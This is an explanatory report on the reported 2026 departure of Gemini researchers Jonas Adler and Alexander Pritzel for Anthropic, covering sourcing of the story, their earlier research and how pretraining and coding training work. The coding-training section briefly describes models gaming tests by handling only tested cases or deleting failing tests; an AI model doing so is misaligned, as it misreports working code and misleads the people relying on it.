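# The departure of Gemini researchers Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel from Google for Anthropic

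## What did Bloomberg report on 24 June 2026, and what is confirmed?

On 24 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two senior researchers on Google's Gemini models, were leaving to join Anthropic, a rival AI company. Adler worked on AI coding, and Pritzel worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Google had lost two better-known people the week before: Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. The news about Adler and Pritzel spread quickly, and some accounts of it contained errors.

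### The companies and where they stood

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Google created it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, in London, with Google Brain, in California. The laboratory builds Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models that answer questions and write text and computer code. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, was the laboratory's chief executive in June 2026.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs it. Its general-purpose models are called Claude. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compete to build frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time.

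Fortune (2025) described Claude as a favourite with developers in June 2025, when Anthropic's latest models beat the best from OpenAI and Google on key tests of software engineering. A year later, much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from Claude Code, its tool for programmers, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026). The same article cites earlier Bloomberg reporting that DeepMind employees and executives worried that Google had no clear offer for businesses that wanted AI coding tools. Google set up a "strike team" to build such tools, then reorganised it to try to catch up with Anthropic, as Woo reported in *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team Amid Struggle to Catch Up*.

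Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3 outperformed every rival model in late 2025, and that OpenAI responded by declaring an internal "code red". Google unveiled its next big model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, but missed that date and then another in mid-July. In early August, Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) that the model was months behind schedule. Even at the May conference, Google's leaders promoted Gemini's low cost rather than its capabilities, according to a news story on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext.

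When Bloomberg's story appeared, Google had not yet released the flagship model it had promised, and its own staff thought the company was weak in coding. One of the two researchers worked on coding, and he was leaving for Anthropic, which Google was trying to catch up with.

### What rests on anonymous sources

Julia Love, who covers Google for Bloomberg, broke the story. The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) says that she and her colleagues relied on anonymous sources and that nobody had formally announced either move. Another retelling, *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push* (McCann, 2026), describes the sources as "people familiar with the matter". They could be teammates, managers, friends or people at Anthropic, so readers can't tell how close they were to the decision.

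Nearly everything specific in the story comes from these people, including the two men's plan to leave, their destination, each man's assignment at Google and their colleagues' high opinion of them. The claim on 24 June was about what the men intended to do. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* describes them as "planning to join" Anthropic, and The Next Web describes them as "planning to leave" Google.

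In a television interview with Bloomberg that week, Love added that Adler "was playing a key role in AI coding" and that Pritzel "was involved on the pre-training side". Playing a key role is a stronger claim than being involved, and some later reports left out this difference. She said Google viewed both men as key contributors to Gemini. The presenter said he understood that their peers regarded them highly, and Love agreed, adding that those peers "were sad to see them go". There is no reason to doubt this, but it is a general impression from unnamed colleagues and doesn't show which parts of Gemini would have been worse without either man.

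The presenter then asked whether this was a mass wave of departures that put Gemini in trouble, or something less severe. Love said that Adler and Pritzel were the only names Bloomberg had reported beyond Shazeer and Jumper, and that "we're talking about a small number of people". But she added that few people in AI "really can move the needle on these models", so individual moves can matter.

Both halves of that answer are plausible, but the second is much harder to check. Losing two people who can noticeably improve a frontier model is serious if only a few dozen such people exist in the world, however many thousands of staff remain, but only a nuisance if there are several hundred. Love did not give a figure or say outright that Adler and Pritzel belonged to this group, though her sources' description of them as key contributors suggests that they did.

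According to the reporting, Google moved computing power from one of Shazeer's projects to a larger pretraining team in London shortly before he announced his departure. Love thought the aim was to boost collaboration, though her newsroom was "still piecing it together". She did not connect Pritzel, who also worked on pretraining, with that team or with the dispute.

### What is on the record

Very little of the June story was attributed to named sources. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), published the day before Bloomberg's report, recorded that Shazeer and Jumper had each announced their own moves. Adler and Pritzel had not announced theirs. Much of the later coverage describes four departures in a week as though the evidence for each were the same, but in June the evidence for Adler's and Pritzel's departures came from leaks rather than public statements.

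The Next Web wrote that neither Google nor Anthropic commented. But the interview with Love included Google's statement that its bench of talent was very deep, and Hassabis made the same point at an event in Cannes. Both accounts could be accurate, since Google could decline to discuss Adler and Pritzel while praising its other researchers. That praise doesn't settle whether the two are leaving.

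Adler's and Pritzel's LinkedIn pages confirm that both were long-serving DeepMind researchers. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 illustrated its account of the Bloomberg story, *曝谷歌再失两员大将，Gemini核心AI研究员要跳槽Anthropic* (2026), with both career histories. The article lists Adler's work on projects for Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and dates Pritzel's arrival at DeepMind to 2014. It attributes its claims about Adler's part in the coding project and Pritzel's in training to people familiar with the matter. Those anonymous sources are the only evidence of what the two men were doing in the months before they left.

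### What the retellings got wrong

Many versions of the story appeared within a day, but their number does not confirm it. The Next Web, The Decoder, McCann and 智东西 all credit Bloomberg, as does the American technology site TechCrunch, whose story survives in Ammon News' *AI researchers continue to leave Google for its rivals* (2026), a repost by a Jordanian news site. TechCrunch also said that it had asked Google for comment. Enterprise DNA (2026), the site of a data-training company, wrote that "Bloomberg and TechCrunch reported the departures", which makes Bloomberg's report look like two independent ones.

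Enterprise DNA also introduced the most consequential error, writing that Adler and Pritzel were "both confirming" that they were leaving. A brief item from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, *谷歌AI人才外流压力加剧*, likewise reported that the two men had recently confirmed the move. Neither outlet quoted a post, an email or an interview in which either man did so. The better-sourced accounts from the same days cite unnamed sources and mention no announcement. Writers probably condensed "Bloomberg reports that they are leaving" into "they confirm that they are leaving". The change matters because it presents a leak as a statement by the two men.

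Descriptions of Adler's role also varied. The Next Web wrote that he "worked on" Google's coding effort, Love gave him "a key role" in it, and 钛媒体 wrote that he led it (主导, to lead or direct). Nothing Love said in the interview supports the claim that he led it. The same brief 钛媒体 item describes Jumper as the person in charge of Google DeepMind, which was Hassabis's job. TechCrunch had called Jumper a "Google DeepMind director", and a translator may have mistaken that rank for the top post.

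Two outlets gave counts that don't match the departures they named. The Next Web called Adler and Pritzel "the second pair to leave for Anthropic in a week", but the same article says that Jumper had gone to Anthropic and Shazeer to OpenAI. That makes three departures for Anthropic that week and one for OpenAI. Enterprise DNA counted Adler and Pritzel as the fourth and fifth significant exits in under a week, but it named only two earlier ones, which would make them the third and fourth.

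The Next Web also gives inconsistent figures for the size of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It reports that Jumper's exit wiped roughly 6%, or more than $245 billion, off Alphabet's market value, which implies a company worth about $4 trillion. A few paragraphs later it puts the company's worth at $2 trillion. The mistake has no bearing on whether the two researchers changed jobs, but it is a reason for some caution about the article's broader claims, such as that four departures in a matter of days amount to a pattern.

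McCann's headline raised a different possibility, that the hires pointed to a scientific push at Anthropic. The guess had some basis, since both men and Jumper had worked on AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But the body of the article describes Adler's work on coding systems and Pritzel's on pretraining. If Anthropic hired them to continue their most recent work, they would be working on Claude. Bloomberg's reporting, as Love described it, did not specify what Anthropic had hired them to do.

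### What has appeared since June

The best evidence that Adler and Pritzel made the planned move comes from two *Fortune* articles by the same reporter. On 10 August, Nolan listed them, with Jumper, among prominent London-based engineers who had "recently exited the company to join Anthropic". On 27 August, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the two had followed Jumper to Anthropic "shortly afterward". Both articles report the move as completed, whereas the June reporting described it as something the two were planning or preparing to do.

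Neither article gives a source for the claim that Adler and Pritzel had left, and neither quotes them. Nolan may have simply repeated Bloomberg's story and changed the tense. But she had interviewed current and former DeepMind staff for both pieces, and they would probably have known whether two prominent colleagues had gone. Google's spokesperson also disputed several points in the 10 August article, including that power was moving from London to California and that Hassabis was an absent leader, but Nolan records no objection to the statement that Adler and Pritzel had left. The lack of a recorded objection is modest evidence that they had, since a false claim about named employees would have been the easiest point to rebut.

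In *Jonas Adler*, an undated profile at KTH, the Stockholm university where he studied for his doctorate, Adler describes himself as a principal research scientist working with Google DeepMind. The profile does not mention Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against his departure, and it cannot show that he was still at Google after June, because he seems to revise the page rarely. It lists Gemini among his past projects and says he currently applies machine learning to "various fundamental scientific problems", which sounds more like his AlphaFold years than a job in AI coding.

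As of early December 2026, neither man is known to have commented publicly on the move. Bloomberg's June report and *Fortune*'s unhedged accounts in August make it reasonable to believe that both left Google and joined Anthropic. *Fortune* did not give either man's last day at Google, first day at Anthropic, title, or team. Bloomberg's description of a coding researcher and a pretraining researcher refers to the jobs they were leaving, and their present roles are unconfirmed.

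## Who are Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel?

Jonas Adler is an applied mathematician who trained in Stockholm and began his career in medical imaging. Alexander Pritzel is a machine-learning researcher who had been at DeepMind since 2014. They worked together on AlphaFold, and later both worked on Gemini. John Jumper co-authored both AlphaFold papers on which they appear.

### Adler's work on medical scans

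Adler studied for his doctorate in applied mathematics at KTH while working as a research scientist at Elekta, a Swedish company that makes radiotherapy machines, and the subjects of his degree and his job largely overlapped. The patent index Patent Leaderboard lists nine patents under the name Jonas Anders Adler, eight of them Elekta's. Several concern radiotherapy planning, and his doctoral supervisor, Ozan Öktem, is a co-inventor of two on medical image analysis.

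His subject was the inverse problem, which means working back from a measurement to whatever produced it. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body along many lines and records how much each beam weakens. Physics makes it easy to calculate the measurements that a known body would produce, but a doctor needs the calculation to run the other way. In his slides, Adler, in *Deep Reconstruction*, wrote the problem as

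$$y = T(x_{\text{true}}) + \delta y$$

where $x_{\text{true}}$ is the image, $T$ is the physical process that turns an image into data, $y$ is the data and $\delta y$ is noise. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. More than one image can fit the same data, and a little noise can change the answer a great deal.

The classical remedy is to search for an image that fits the data and also looks plausible. One common method, total variation, penalises images whose brightness fluctuates a lot. But someone has to define in advance what counts as plausible. A neural network can learn this from examples instead, but if it has no built-in knowledge of the scanner, it must also learn the scanner's physics, and in 2017 nobody had made that work for scans of the size hospitals use.

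Adler and Öktem (2017), in *Learned Primal-dual Reconstruction*, combined the two approaches. They started from an existing algorithm that keeps two running estimates, one of the image and one in the space of the measurements. In each round the algorithm simulates a scan of its current image and uses the result to update the measurement estimate. It then projects that estimate back into image space and updates the image. Adler and Öktem kept the simulated scan and the back-projection, which contain the physics, and replaced the two fixed update rules with small neural networks. Leaving out some bookkeeping, one round is

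$$h_i = \Gamma_i\big(h_{i-1},\, T(f_{i-1}),\, g\big), \qquad f_i = \Lambda_i\big(f_{i-1},\, T^{*}(h_i)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the real scan data, $f$ is the image, $h$ is the measurement estimate, $T^{*}$ is the back-projection, and $\Gamma_i$ and $\Lambda_i$ are the networks. The method runs ten such rounds. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the average squared error of the final image.

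In their first attempt, they only swapped networks into the old algorithm, and the result did about as well as traditional methods. They made large gains when they loosened the algorithm's structure by giving it some memory of earlier rounds, letting the networks learn how to combine the old estimate with the simulated scan, and training separate networks for each round.

On low-dose scans of human anatomy, the method scored 6.6 decibels higher than total variation and 2.2 decibels higher than a network that cleans up a conventional reconstruction. Decibels are logarithmic, so these gains cut the mean squared error by factors of roughly 4.6 and 1.7. Adler and Öktem judged the method fast enough for urgent clinical use based on its computing time, not a trial on patients.

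*Sparse View Tomographic Reconstruction of Elongated Objects using Learned Primal-Dual Networks* (2024) describes Learned Primal-Dual as the state of the art among learned iterative methods for CT, and *Single-View Tomographic Reconstruction Using Learned Primal Dual* (2025) still builds on it.

Adler writes on his personal website that he joined DeepMind's Science team in June 2019. He defended his thesis that October. *Data-driven Methods in Inverse Problems* (Adler, 2019) collected six papers, with the stated aim of developing practical methods that could scale to medical use. The opponent, who questions the candidate at a Swedish defence, was Thomas Pock. Adler had used neural networks to rebuild an algorithm named after Pock and another mathematician.

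### Pritzel's work on learning and uncertainty

In 2015, early in his time at DeepMind, Pritzel was the third of eight authors on an influential paper about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. DeepMind's earlier Deep Q-Network had reached human-level scores on many Atari games by estimating the long-run reward of each available action and taking the best one. This method works for a joystick with a few positions but not for a robot arm. Even if each of seven joints had only three settings, the program would have to compare $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations at every step, and finer control would multiply that number.

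Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, used two networks to get around this. The first, the actor, takes in the current situation and outputs an action directly. The second, the critic, estimates the total future reward that the action will bring. Training moves the critic's estimate towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'\big(s', \mu'(s')\big)$$

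where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, $\mu'$ is a copy of the actor, $Q'$ is a copy of the critic, and $\gamma$ is a number that discounts later rewards. Training then adjusts the actor in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. No search over possible actions is necessary, because calculus gives the effect of a small change in each joint.

The critic helps to produce its own training target, so its errors can compound. Lillicrap and colleagues adapted two remedies from the Atari work. They trained on random samples of stored experience, and they computed the targets with copies of the networks that changed only slowly. When they removed these copies, learning was very poor in many of the environments.

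The method, which its inventors called DDPG, used the same algorithm and settings to solve more than 20 simulated physics tasks, including balancing a pole, gripping objects and walking. On many of them, some training runs did better than a planning program that had full access to the simulator's physics. Results were less consistent in a driving game, where some runs completed a circuit and others never learned to drive sensibly. Later work continued to refer to DDPG. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) describes it in detail, along with an extension that lets information about rewards spread faster.

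Pritzel also wrote *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) with Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Charles Blundell. Neural networks can be confident even when they are wrong. Most researchers working on this problem used Bayesian methods, which track many possible settings of a network's parameters at once and can be hard to run on large networks. Pritzel and his coauthors proposed training several ordinary networks separately and combining their predictions. If the networks disagree, a user has reason to distrust the answer.

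Each network is trained with a proper scoring rule, a measure that gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. Over many cases, a network that reports 90% for events that happen 60% of the time will score worse than one that reports 60%. The authors also tried to smooth the network's predictions with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs chosen to increase the network's error. Other researchers had already used ensembles to improve accuracy. The authors claimed novelty for studying ensembles as a measure of uncertainty and for comparing them with the best approximate Bayesian methods. They tested the approach on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show that it could scale.

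### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need the shape to understand how the protein works. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

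The system first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The system can also use similar structures that experimenters have already solved.

A part of the network called the Evoformer then works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each amino acid. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids, with information about their relative positions. Over 48 blocks, the Evoformer uses each table to update the other. Some updates involve three amino acids at a time, because distances in space have to be consistent. If A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.

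The structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. It can break the chain while doing this, which lets it adjust every part of the protein at once. The system feeds its output back through the whole network several times and estimates how reliable the prediction is at each position. Finally, a conventional physics model fixes impossible bonds, though this does not make the prediction more accurate.

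The training is relevant to Pritzel's later work because it used some of the same techniques and the same family of hardware as the training of a frontier model, though on a much smaller scale. Besides learning from known structures, the network learned to fill in hidden entries in the table of related sequences, an exercise the team borrowed from the language model BERT. The team also used a trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. The main run took about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, and fine-tuning took about four more days.

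The team entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a 2020 blind test in which entrants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On a larger set of newer structures, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. Accuracy fell substantially when the search found fewer than about 30 related sequences, and the system was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other kinds of chain.

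The paper has 34 authors. According to its statement of contributions, Jumper and Hassabis led the research, and Pritzel and Adler were among the 13 people who developed the network's architecture and training, the core of the system.

Pritzel had the larger role. He is listed third among the authors and is one of 19 who share equal credit, one of ten who wrote the paper, and one of 11 who filed patent applications on the work. Adler is listed nineteenth and is in none of those three groups. He had joined DeepMind only about a year before CASP14 began, which may partly explain the difference.

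### AlphaFold 3

Proteins function mostly by binding to other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 was mainly a tool for proteins alone. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to complexes that can also contain DNA, RNA, ions and the small molecules that make up many drugs. DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

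AlphaFold 3 still begins with sequences and a search for related ones, but it processes the related sequences in only four blocks. A simpler component, the pairformer, does most of the processing of the table of pairs. The biggest change is at the end, where a diffusion model replaces the old structure module. During training, the model receives atom coordinates with random noise added and must recover the true positions. It learns the details of chemical bonds from removing a little noise and the overall shape from removing a lot. To make a prediction, the system starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Different random starts give different answers, so a normal run produces 25 candidates and picks the one with the highest confidence score.

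The team tested AlphaFold 3 on drug-like molecules using a benchmark of 428 structures, and counted a prediction as correct if the molecule lay within 2 ångströms of its true position. AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed standard docking programs such as Vina, even though those programs received information from the solved structure that a chemist would not have in practice. It also improved on an earlier AlphaFold version at predicting how proteins bind to each other, and especially to antibodies, though the antibody results used 1,000 random starts instead of the usual five. It was less accurate on RNA than the best entry in the 2022 round of CASP, which had help from human experts.

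Diffusion introduced new errors. AlphaFold 3 can predict orderly structure in regions of a protein that have no fixed shape. The team reduced this problem by training the model on predictions from an older AlphaFold version, which represents such regions as long, loose loops. In 4.4% of the benchmark cases, the model still produced a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one.

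Adler is second in the list of authors and Pritzel sixth. The first eight names are in alphabetical order, and the alphabet starts again with the ninth, so the order marks out a leading group of eight without ranking the people in it. Adler had moved into this group from the middle of the AlphaFold 2 list. Pritzel, Richard Evans, Tim Green and Olaf Ronneberger were the only four people who belonged both to this group and to the group with equal credit on AlphaFold 2.

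Jumper's name comes last, a position that in biology usually goes to a senior leader of the project. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The Next Web reported that he spent nearly nine years at DeepMind, a period that covers all of Adler's known time there and most of Pritzel's. A shared project is not evidence that Jumper recruited them to Anthropic, but the three men must have known one another's work well, which helps explain why people assumed that Adler and Pritzel had followed him.

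### From proteins to Gemini

Adler seems to have gone from AlphaFold 3 to Gemini with little or no gap. The AlphaFold 3 team was still gathering test cases in December 2023, and the paper appeared the following May. The earliest Gemini model on his LinkedIn page is 1.5, which Google announced in February 2024. His job title also rose over those years, from staff research scientist in an older version of his KTH profile, which doesn't mention Gemini, to principal research scientist in the newer version, which does.

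It is less clear when Pritzel moved to pretraining. Bloomberg reported that he was working on it by June 2026 but did not say when he began. 钛媒体 described him as "deeply involved" (深度参与) in training models but gave no details of his work.

The change of field was smaller than it sounds. Adler's early method had the physics of a scanner built into it, and AlphaFold 2 had a good deal of geometry built in. In AlphaFold 3, Abramson and colleagues removed much of that geometry and found that they didn't need it. They also found that some of the model's abilities peaked early and began to decline while others were still improving, a problem familiar to people who train language models. They responded by changing how often each kind of data appeared in training, and they chose the final version by a weighted average of many test scores. Someone who has done this for molecules has relevant experience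 for a job in pretraining. The link to Adler's coding work is looser, since none of the papers described here is about teaching a model to program.

The contributor lists in Google's technical reports on Gemini show little about what either man did. They contain more than a thousand names and don't distinguish a person who designed a crucial part of the training from one who spent a few weeks on a test. They also don't show how hard a contributor would be to replace. The AlphaFold 2 paper, with 34 authors and initials beside each task, is a far better record of individual work, but it describes what the two men were doing at least five years before they left Google.

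## What do coding and pretraining researchers do, and why did Google need them in 2026?

Pretraining, Pritzel's field, gives a model most of its knowledge. Post-training then teaches the model to carry out a job. For coding, Adler's field, this means learning to change a working program without breaking it. Google had years of experience in both fields but was behind Anthropic in coding.

### How pretraining works

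Pretraining starts with choosing data. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the company collected public web pages, code, images, audio and video, and used new methods to filter out poor material and remove duplicates. Filtering has become harder as machine-written text has spread across the web. Jeff Dean, then one of Gemini's technical leads, said that text from weaker models can make a new model worse, according to an attendee's notes posted under the name gdymind.

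The team must also decide how much of each kind of data to use. Dean compared pretraining to a zero-sum game. If the total amount of training is fixed, more code means less of something else, such as medical text or Hindi. For Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, Google used more code, and more varied code, than before.

The training exercise itself is simple. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its average error over all $D$ tokens, called the loss, is

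$$L = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{t=1}^{D}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gave 1%, the loss is 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to lower the loss a little. Nobody has to label the text, so the method works on trillions of tokens. A model can't predict the next token of a program well without keeping track of what the variables hold and what each function does, so it learns a good deal about programming.

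A laboratory can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once, so researchers train many small models and extrapolate from them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to learn how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more data (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

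In one experiment they set nine computing budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. A model that was too small couldn't learn enough, and one that was too large used up its budget before it had read enough. Plotted against size, the loss at each budget formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. The team fitted a line through the nine low points and extended it to a budget almost 200 times larger than any in the experiment. They also fitted a formula to the results of their small runs:

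$$\hat L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. $E$ is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The $N$ term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the $D$ term is the penalty for too little training. Both approaches led to roughly the same advice, to increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate.

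The final training run also has to keep going when hardware fails. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, spread over more than one data centre, and hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. If every failure meant a ten-minute wait for replacement machines, three failures an hour would waste half the time. Google's engineers wrote software that drops the broken section and continues on the rest at about 97% of full speed, which cut each delay to tens of seconds.

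Some faults are harder to notice because a chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error, and the mistake can then spread through the model. When a training step on Gemini 2.5 looked suspicious, the system repeated it and compared the results chip by chip. It repeated about one step in 400, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall.

Large models can also become unstable during training for mathematical reasons, making the loss jump suddenly. Whoever is monitoring the run then has to decide whether to wait, change a setting, or return to an earlier saved copy and lose the training done since. About 4.5% of the training steps for Gemini 2.5 were repeats or rollbacks that the team made while debugging.

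### What a wrong decision costs

A common rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, $C$, as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For every token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

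$$6 \times 10^{11} \times \left(2 \times 10^{13}\right) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. Google rates the type of TPU that trained Gemini 2.5 at about 459 trillion operations a second. One group of 8,960, running at half that speed, would need about 68 days. Half is a realistic assumption, since Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, got up to 57.4% of the theoretical maximum from Google's chips on a much smaller model. The biggest runs of 2026 probably needed far more computing than this example.

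If the team puts too little code into the mixture and discovers this only when it tests the finished model, post-training can fix some of the problem. Fixing it fully takes another two months on the same machines, while rivals release new models and other projects at Google wait for the chips.

The choice of size is just as hard to reverse. The DeepMind experiments suggested training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. At that ratio, $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations would train a model with about 316 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens. The model in the example has 100 billion parameters and 200 tokens for each, ten times the recommended number. Laboratories often do this on purpose, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. Each token of an answer takes less than a third as much computation with 100 billion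 parameters as with 316 billion. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many people end up using the model, which the laboratory has to guess before training begins.

The calculation is more complicated still for Gemini, because each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, a design that Shazeer helped develop. The $N$ in the rule is then the number of parameters used for each token, not the total.

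AI companies have made this kind of expensive mistake before. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from small runs that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. They had measured some runs partway through, on a schedule meant for longer training, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. Other laboratories followed the advice. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, which by the rule above took about $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations and scored better on a large range of tests.

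So competent researchers with plenty of small experiments could still misjudge the right size for a model by a factor of several. Someone who has seen a forecast fail on a large run has some idea which forecasts to distrust. Few people can have much of this experience, because a laboratory does only a few runs on this scale and a fraction of its staff make the main decisions. Training small models is good practice for choosing data, but it does little to prepare researchers for working with a machine that breaks several times an hour.

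### How a model learns to do software work

A pretrained model can continue a program that someone has started, but an agent has to find the fault in a program it has never seen, fix it and check that the fix works.

Researchers first build tasks, which typically contain a copy of a real project with a bug in it, a description of the bug, and automatic tests that a correct repair will pass. The model works on an isolated computer, where it can open and edit files, run the program and read the error messages. When it stops, another program runs the tests and turns the result into a reward. This is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Pritzel worked on with simulated robots in 2015. Google used more computing power for this training in Gemini 2.5 than in earlier models, and included tasks that needed many steps across all the files of a project.

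In one widely used version, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Suppose that two of eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, gives each success a score of +0.75 and each failure a score of −0.25. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and the actions in the failed ones less likely. Google's report does not give the algorithm behind Gemini, but this example shows why the choice of tasks matters so much. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Someone has to keep finding problems that the current model solves only some of the time, because the old ones become too easy as the model improves.

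Another problem is that tests check only what their author thought of. A model may pass by writing code that handles only the tested cases, or by deleting a test that fails, and training will then reward it for cheating. Researchers have to read a lot of the model's work to catch this.

Long tasks are harder to complete and to train on. If a model gets 99% of its steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will finish 90% of the time. Good agents do better than this because they notice and correct their mistakes, but they need practice on long tasks to learn how, and each attempt is slow and expensive. A single pass or fail at the end also gives very little information about which step went wrong.

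Google made large gains this way. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in open-source projects, the score rose from 34.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 67.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, it rose from 16.9% to 82.2%. Adler worked on both generations, though nothing public shows how much of the improvement was his. Google still trailed Anthropic in coding, although it described its results as state of the art.

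Post-training may not be enough to close such a gap. Aakanksha Chowdhery led pretraining work on early Gemini models and on PaLM, an older Google model. In TWIML AI's *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* (2025), she argued that next-token prediction is limited preparation for work with many steps, and that the data and objectives of pretraining have to change as well. If she is right, a company that has fallen behind in coding needs pretraining researchers as much as it needs coding researchers.

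### Google's coding strike team

Google chose Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining specialist, to lead its attempt to catch up. The Information reported this in April 2026 in *Google Creates Strike Team to Improve Coding Models*, and other outlets repeated it. Borgeaud shared first-author credit for the Chinchilla paper with three other researchers. In December 2025, The MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* introduced him as "a pre-training lead for Gemini 3".

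According to McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, three people told The Information that Borgeaud led the team. She cites one source who said that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved. Brin's memo to staff about the effort also supports the account of his involvement. He wrote, "We must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. The team worked on long jobs, such as writing new software from scratch, in which a model has to read through files and work out what the user wants.

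Google formed the team partly because people inside DeepMind thought Anthropic's coding tools were better, and partly to improve its own productivity. The head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, and Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in February that coding agents wrote about half of Google's. Google's managers would have found a gap that wide hard to ignore, even though the comparison is rough. The two executives may not have been counting the same thing, and Google has far more old code to maintain.

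Brin also had a longer-term reason for wanting better coding. He told employees it was a step towards AI that can improve itself, because an agent that writes good code, combined with AI that can do mathematics and run experiments, could take over much of an AI researcher's job. He ordered every Gemini engineer to use Google's internal agents for complicated tasks. Google also ranked teams by how much they used its internal coding tool, Jetski. The ranking didn't measure how useful the tool was, and engineers could raise their team's rank by giving it unnecessary work.

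The plan relied heavily on Google's own code, which looks very different from the public code that most coding models are trained on. A model trained on that code should be more useful to Google's engineers, but heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* explains that Google can't release such a model because it contains trade secrets. The benefit to customers was supposed to come later, when engineers with better tools built better public models. That may be worthwhile, but it's a slow way to compete with Claude Code, which customers could already buy.

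In July, after the reports about Adler and Pritzel, Woo wrote in The Information that Google was reorganising the team, which was only months old. Google wanted to change how it trained its models so that they would improve at coding and other work, such as making presentations. Anthropic and OpenAI were also extending their coding tools to office work. The changes also gave a formal structure to the team, which had started as a short-term group.

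Woo's sources explained the reorganisation as an effort to catch up with Anthropic, and a temporary team that is becoming permanent would need a formal structure even if nobody had left. One departure could still have affected the timing or the choice of leaders, but there is no public evidence that it did.

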